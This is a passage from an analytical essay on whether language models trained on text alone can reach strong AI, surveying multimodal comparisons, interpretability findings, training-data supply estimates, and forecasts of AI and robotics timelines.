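These comparisons make it hard to argue that a model needs to take in images to do advanced mathematics or write good code. They can't show how much images would have added, because the models differ in many other ways:

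- their size and internal design;
- the amount and quality of their training text (over 32 trillion tokens for V4, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*);
- how much reinforcement learning they had, and on which tasks;
- how long they may reason before answering.

V4's training text may also include answers written by multimodal models, in which case it learned from pictures at second hand.

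DeepSeek has since provided a closer comparison by adding vision to V4 Flash. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* reports that the new version beat its predecessor on six of seven text tests, losing only on one about finding software vulnerabilities. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that adding vision need not make a model worse at text. They don't show whether the images themselves helped, because adding vision also involves more training of every kind. The July update had already raised the text-only Flash from 40 to 50 on the index.

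### Drawings made of text

A model can also receive a drawing as text. SVG code describes a picture by its shapes, such as a black circle of radius 5 at a certain point, and ASCII art builds pictures from typed characters. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined the internals of several of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether they connect such drawings with ordinary descriptions.

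The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. One feature was active when the model read about eyes in several languages. It was also active at the symbols that stood for eyes in drawings made of text, which were @ signs in an ASCII face and small circles in SVG code. They had removed any comments that named the parts.

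The feature depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but an @ sign that followed a few characters suggesting the top of a head did. In SVG, the feature stopped activating when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face. The model reads the code from beginning to end, so it had probably not yet read enough to identify the circles as eyes.

Tarng and colleagues then changed the features while a model was drawing. They found a feature for smiles by looking for ones that were active on plain sentences. Turning it down while the model copied an SVG smiley produced a frown, and a smaller change produced a straight mouth. Turning up a feature for cats added ears and whiskers. So the model uses some of the same features to write about a smile and to draw one in code. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they chose examples that illustrate the effect, so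 the results don't show how common such features are.

The sharing may not extend to real images. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared the parts of multimodal models that handle equivalent tasks in text and in pictures, and found them largely separate. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer could be swapped between the two forms, but those that processed the data could not. Feeding the model's representation of a picture from a later layer back into an earlier one reduced the performance gap between pictures and text by about a third. This again suggests that the model extracted the information too late to use it fully.

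Claude models accept images, so their features for eyes and smiles may come partly from pictures. DeepSeek's V4 models take in only text. Willison asked them for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he had made popular. V4-Flash put the wings on the handlebars and the feet on the pedals. V4-Pro drew the bicycle well but gave the pelican an enormous body and only one wing. A model can therefore learn from text alone roughly how the parts of a bird and a bicycle fit together, although by now its training text may include other attempts at the same drawing.

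## What the question implies for timelines to strong AI

People who think text is enough tend to expect strong AI sooner than people who think intelligence needs senses. But forecasts also depend on which abilities count as strong AI and on how quickly developers could collect any missing data.

### What has to happen first

Developers already have a method for training models to do many kinds of desk work. They train a model on text, code and usually images, then let it practise on tasks a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. AI research is mostly reading, mathematics and programming. If this method is enough for research, developers don't have to solve perception first, and progress can continue as long as they can find computing power, money and checkable tasks.

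If strong AI needs physical understanding that people rarely write down, researchers must first find a way to learn it from video or from acting in the world, and then gather the data. Nobody can extrapolate from past trends how long it will take to discover such a method, so people who hold this view usually give later dates or none.

Another possibility is that other modalities contain nothing essential but developers run short of text. Pictures and video would then matter only as extra tokens, and their effect on when strong AI arrives would depend on how many tokens they supply.

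### How long the text will last

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the supply of text on the web in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The paper starts from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index, which average about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the middle estimate to 510 trillion.

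| Source | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| All text on the indexed web | 510 |
| The same, plus text that search engines can't reach | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10–40% of the text is good enough to use after developers remove duplicates. But a model can train on the same text several times, which multiplies the effective supply by two to five, according to *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the study. The two corrections roughly cancel, leaving about 400 trillion tokens.

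The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives about 330 trillion, so the text would run out around the end of 2028. The full model's median is also 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. DeepSeek's V4 line, trained on a little over 32 trillion tokens, is behind this trend, which implies about 58 trillion for 2026. A developer starting from V4's total would have until about 2029.

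Adding images and video to the indexed text would make the supply of training data about four times as large, but with demand growing 2.4-fold a year, it would last only about 20 months longer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, which would add about 15 months at that growth rate. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video can't prevent a shortage.

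Even this short extension assumes that a token of video can replace a token of text, but in experiments by Tong and colleagues, silent video did little to improve a model's predictions of language. The image total also depends on the encoding, since DALL-E's produces four times as many tokens per picture as the one Tong and colleagues used. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* counted pictures instead of tokens, put the total at 8 to 23 trillion, and projected that vision models would run out of them between 2030 and 2070.

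Epoch estimates that all usable data in 2030 will total between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The high end is 50 times the low end, a difference of about four and a half years of growth, so the uncertainty is much larger than anything pictures would add.

Developers can also generate data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training repeatedly on a model's own output can make the output of later models repetitive and unrealistic, but it works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can reject wrong answers. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the data shortage. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* listed investors, regulation, chips, energy and the automation of research, but not data, as the most likely reasons for growth to depart from its trend before 2030.

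A shortage of text is a weak reason to think strong AI is far off. The serious arguments for long timelines concern what text leaves out and how models learn.

### The case for a long wait

LeCun left Meta and in January 2026 launched Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a company in Paris. According to Quartz, its website opened with the statement that real intelligence "does not start in language". AMI builds world models, systems that predict what will happen after a given action. A robot with such a model could compare the likely results of tilting a cup by different amounts and choose a tilt that wouldn't spill the contents.

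In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". AMI had raised over $1 billion by then, so some investors take him seriously, but their backing is weak evidence that he is right.

Even if LeCun is right that text alone is not enough, the arrival date of strong AI may not change much, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train their main models on images too. He objects that those models still handle the physical world badly. At a conference in July 2026, he said that language models were "completely useless" for signals such as industrial video (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He pointed out that there are still no domestic robots, and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

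In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, explains why models trained on language got ahead of models trained on video. He compares language models to an indirect brain scanner. People worked out how to divide the world into objects, causes and intentions, then wrote down the results, and a language model copies some of those results without discovering how people reached them. A video model has no such results to copy, so it has to find the useful descriptions itself.

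In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), an interview with Patel, Levine described much the same problem that LeCun illustrated with a falling pen. A model that learns from video of a street could use all its capacity to model the physics of the clouds and have none left for the pedestrians, whereas a sentence about the street already omits the clouds' water droplets.

If Levine's explanation is right, a language model's success at reading and writing is poor evidence that the same training would work on raw experience. Language models may be good at whatever people have already put into words and much worse at forming ideas nobody has had. That would seriously limit their use in research, but it is hard to test because most new ideas combine old ones, and a model that copies human thinking might be able to do that too.

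Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, rejects both text alone and the usual way of adding other modalities as routes to general intelligence. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he argues that a general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. He doubts that predicting words teaches a model how the world works. Researchers have recovered the state of the board from inside a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, but Spiegel replies that Othello is a game of symbols that two people can play with pen and paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor.

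He also thinks a model can imitate knowledge with rules about words. People know that "the fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges are. A system could avoid the sentence by learning a separate rule for which nouns may go inside which others. There would be absurdly many rules, but a huge collection of text might be enough to learn them. The Othello network gives this some support because it learned shortcuts that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty if the move to it was not listed before the move to another square.

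Spiegel thinks adding pictures doesn't fix this. Developers usually train separate parts for separate modalities and then connect them through a shared set of internal numbers. One picture can have many correct captions, and one instruction can lead to many correct movements, so giving matching items similar numbers loses a lot of detail. The parts that turn those numbers back into words or pictures have to fill in the missing detail, and their outputs may be inconsistent. He would prefer one perception system for everything a machine sees, including writing, and one action system for everything it does. That would require data from acting in the world, which he says developers don't have.

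Spiegel's complaint about separate parts is weaker than it was, because developers can train one model on several modalities from the start, as Tong and colleagues did. But in their work, training on text gave limited help with images, and vice versa, so joint training hasn't produced the unified concepts he wants either. His claim that current methods won't reach AGI depends heavily on his definition of AGI, which would exclude a system that could do everyone's office work but couldn't untie a knot.

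David Silver and Richard Sutton also want machines to learn from acting, but they don't expect a long wait. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* sets out their history of the field, in which AlphaGo learned in simulations, GPT-3 began a period of learning from human data, and learning from experience comes next. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Learning from experience* (2026).

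A model can learn from experience entirely through text, by acting and observing the results. It needs cameras and robots only for experience of the physical world. So someone can agree with Silver and Sutton that copying people has limits and still expect rapid progress in areas where a computer can run the experiments.

### The case for a short wait

In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 entry for a prize on the future of AI, the forum user porby gave a median estimate of about 2030 for AGI. He argued from how much GPT-3 could do despite severe restrictions, not from a claim that text contains everything. The model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, and keeps no memory of its internal state except the text itself. He wrote that the field had captured "way too much of intelligence with way too little effort", and he expected a little more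 effort to capture much more.

Part of this argument has held up well. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more computation and lets them use the text as working memory. Models improved enormously at mathematics and programming without any breakthrough in perception. But the argument gives no way to tell how much of intelligence models still lack, so the choice of 2030 rested more on judgement than on calculation.

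Other forecasters extrapolate from software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in time taken by a skilled person, for a model to succeed at it half the time. METR reported 214 minutes for GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In METR's older data, this length doubled about every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

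From 16 hours in March 2026, reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven.

| If the horizon doubles every | One month's work | One year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

People who watch AI's progress on software tasks talk about strong AI arriving within the next few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% probability that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

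The extrapolation has weak points. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to do a job. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with a clear result. A year of research involves choosing the problem, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and abandoning ideas that looked good, and no one knows whether those abilities improve at the same rate.

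### What has changed in 2026

Models have kept improving at mathematics, so anyone who expected them to stall there was wrong. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

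Mathematics is a favourable case for learning from text, because it is written in symbols and a computer can verify the answer. Astra also accepts images, so its score isn't evidence about text-only training. But nothing in the results suggests that a mathematician needs to have handled physical objects, which is roughly what we would expect if all abstract thought depended on a body.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Silver and Sutton want. It puts a model in small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the model has to learn by acting. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported a best model score of 0.50% at the test's release in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Astra reached 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's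 own tools for managing what the model remembers, so a good part of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of a long game.

A high score on the newer ARC games counts against a prediction that models trained mainly on human data can't learn from acting in unfamiliar settings. It also makes the sceptical forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI and AGI will still not be imminent* look outdated, because the post's reasons included low scores on earlier ARC puzzles. But the games consist of clean grids of colours that change one step at a time. They have no friction, glare or slippery handles, and a model can start again without penalty. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence about learning from digital experience than about learning from physical experience.

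Evidence on automating research is mixed. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and newer models have come out since, but these cases suggest that writing and running experiments is easier to automate than judging whether the results are any good.

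Robots have progressed less. When Levine spoke to Patel in September 2025, the robots of his company, Physical Intelligence, could fold laundry and try to tidy the kitchen of an unfamiliar home. Their model's memory covered only about the last second, but they could still handle surprises. When Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out, the robot turned them the right way before folding them, and when it picked up two T-shirts by accident, it put one back.

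Levine calls this a very early beginning. He wants a robot that can take one set of instructions and run a household for six months, including shopping, cooking by six o'clock and learning from its mistakes. His company's robot dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train multimodal models. He didn't know how much more data would be needed, and said the better question was how much it takes to make a robot useful enough to keep collecting data while it works.

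The design of these robots suggests that LeCun's dismissal of language models is too strong. Levine's team started from Gemma, an open language model from Google, with a vision encoder attached, and added a part that produces movements. Before moving, the model can write a plan, such as picking up the dish and then the sponge. Levine says its earlier training supplies common sense, for example about what a slippery-floor sign means. Once the robots were good enough, his team could also improve them by standing beside them and telling them what to do. Text can't teach a robot how hard to squeeze with its gripper, but it evidently means the robot doesn't have to learn everything else by trial and error.

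Levine, who has a company to promote, gave a median estimate of five years, or 2030, for a robot that runs a household. Patel reminded him that Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and that they had taken more than a decade to reach the public. Levine answered that perception is much better now, and that a robot can drop a plate and learn from it, while a car can't safely learn from a crash. His point about learning from mistakes is reasonable for dishes, but weaker for tasks where a mistake could injure someone, such as carrying boiling water near a child.

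Vincent Sitzmann of MIT describes a harder target in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. He wants to load a trained AI onto a robot it has never encountered and have the AI work out its surroundings and its new body. He calls this a "decades-out goal". He and Levine may not disagree, since an AI could run a house without being able to adapt to an unfamiliar body.

### Forecasts of different things

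Two other sets of forecasts cover AI in general. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users answer separate questions about a "weakly general" AI and a "general" one. Among other things, the general system must be able to assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robotic hands. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published its median forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

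| Who | What they forecast | Median or target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| porby, in 2022 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Levine, in 2025 | A robot that runs a household | 2030 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
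| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The requirement for physical skill probably explains part of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus questions, though the later one also has harder written tests. The institute's forecasts don't fit a pattern of early dates for thinking and late dates for physical work. Its definition of AGI requires outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which excludes plumbers, nurses and cooks. Yet its experts' date for AGI is 20 years later than Levine's date for a robot that cooks dinner.

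The definition also covers every occupation, including rare ones with little written training material, so a system that was excellent at 95% of desk jobs would still fail to meet it. Some mainly non-physical jobs, such as reading X-rays or editing film, depend on perception. An automated AI researcher would not need to do these jobs, so someone could expect one in 2028 and AGI, as the institute defines it, much later without contradiction.

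The dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, an outcome the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Half of that probability falls before 2050, which implies a chance of about 40% by then, although combining medians from a group isn't exact. Their unconditional median date would therefore be later than 2050. However, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

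The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far success on tests carries over to whole jobs, and whether text is enough is only one part of that. A forecaster who thought text was entirely sufficient might still predict strong AI in 2050, because they think models are unreliable or that long projects are different in kind from tests.

### Whether automated research could supply what text lacks

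If AI systems trained on text can take over AI research, a gap in their physical understanding may not last. LeCun and his colleagues developed JEPA with mathematics, code and graphs of training results. A system that is good at those things could look for a better method of learning from video even if it couldn't catch a ball. Training on text would then only need to produce an AI researcher good enough to find out what else strong AI requires.

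How long the rest took would depend on whether the main obstacle is the learning method or the data. A thousand robots could together match the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake in 16 hours. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a child, collecting the data would add little delay. If robots needed a thousand times as much experience as a child, the same fleet, working 20 hours a day, would take 800 days to collect it.

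That calculation favors the robots, because a thousand machines in one warehouse would mostly see the same things. As Levine pointed out, successive moments of a robot's experience are highly correlated, so they add little new information for the amount of data. Developers would need robots in many different homes and workplaces, and a robot that fails once a month takes months to test. Simulation could speed this up, but it teaches a robot only the physics that someone has managed to simulate. Faster research wouldn't shorten the time it takes a motor to wear out in testing, or secure permission to put ten thousand prototypes in people's homes.

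This route depends on automated research reaching beyond engineering. If models remain good at running experiments but poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, as in the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied, human researchers will still have to find the new method. With much faster assistants, they would find it sooner than LeCun expects.
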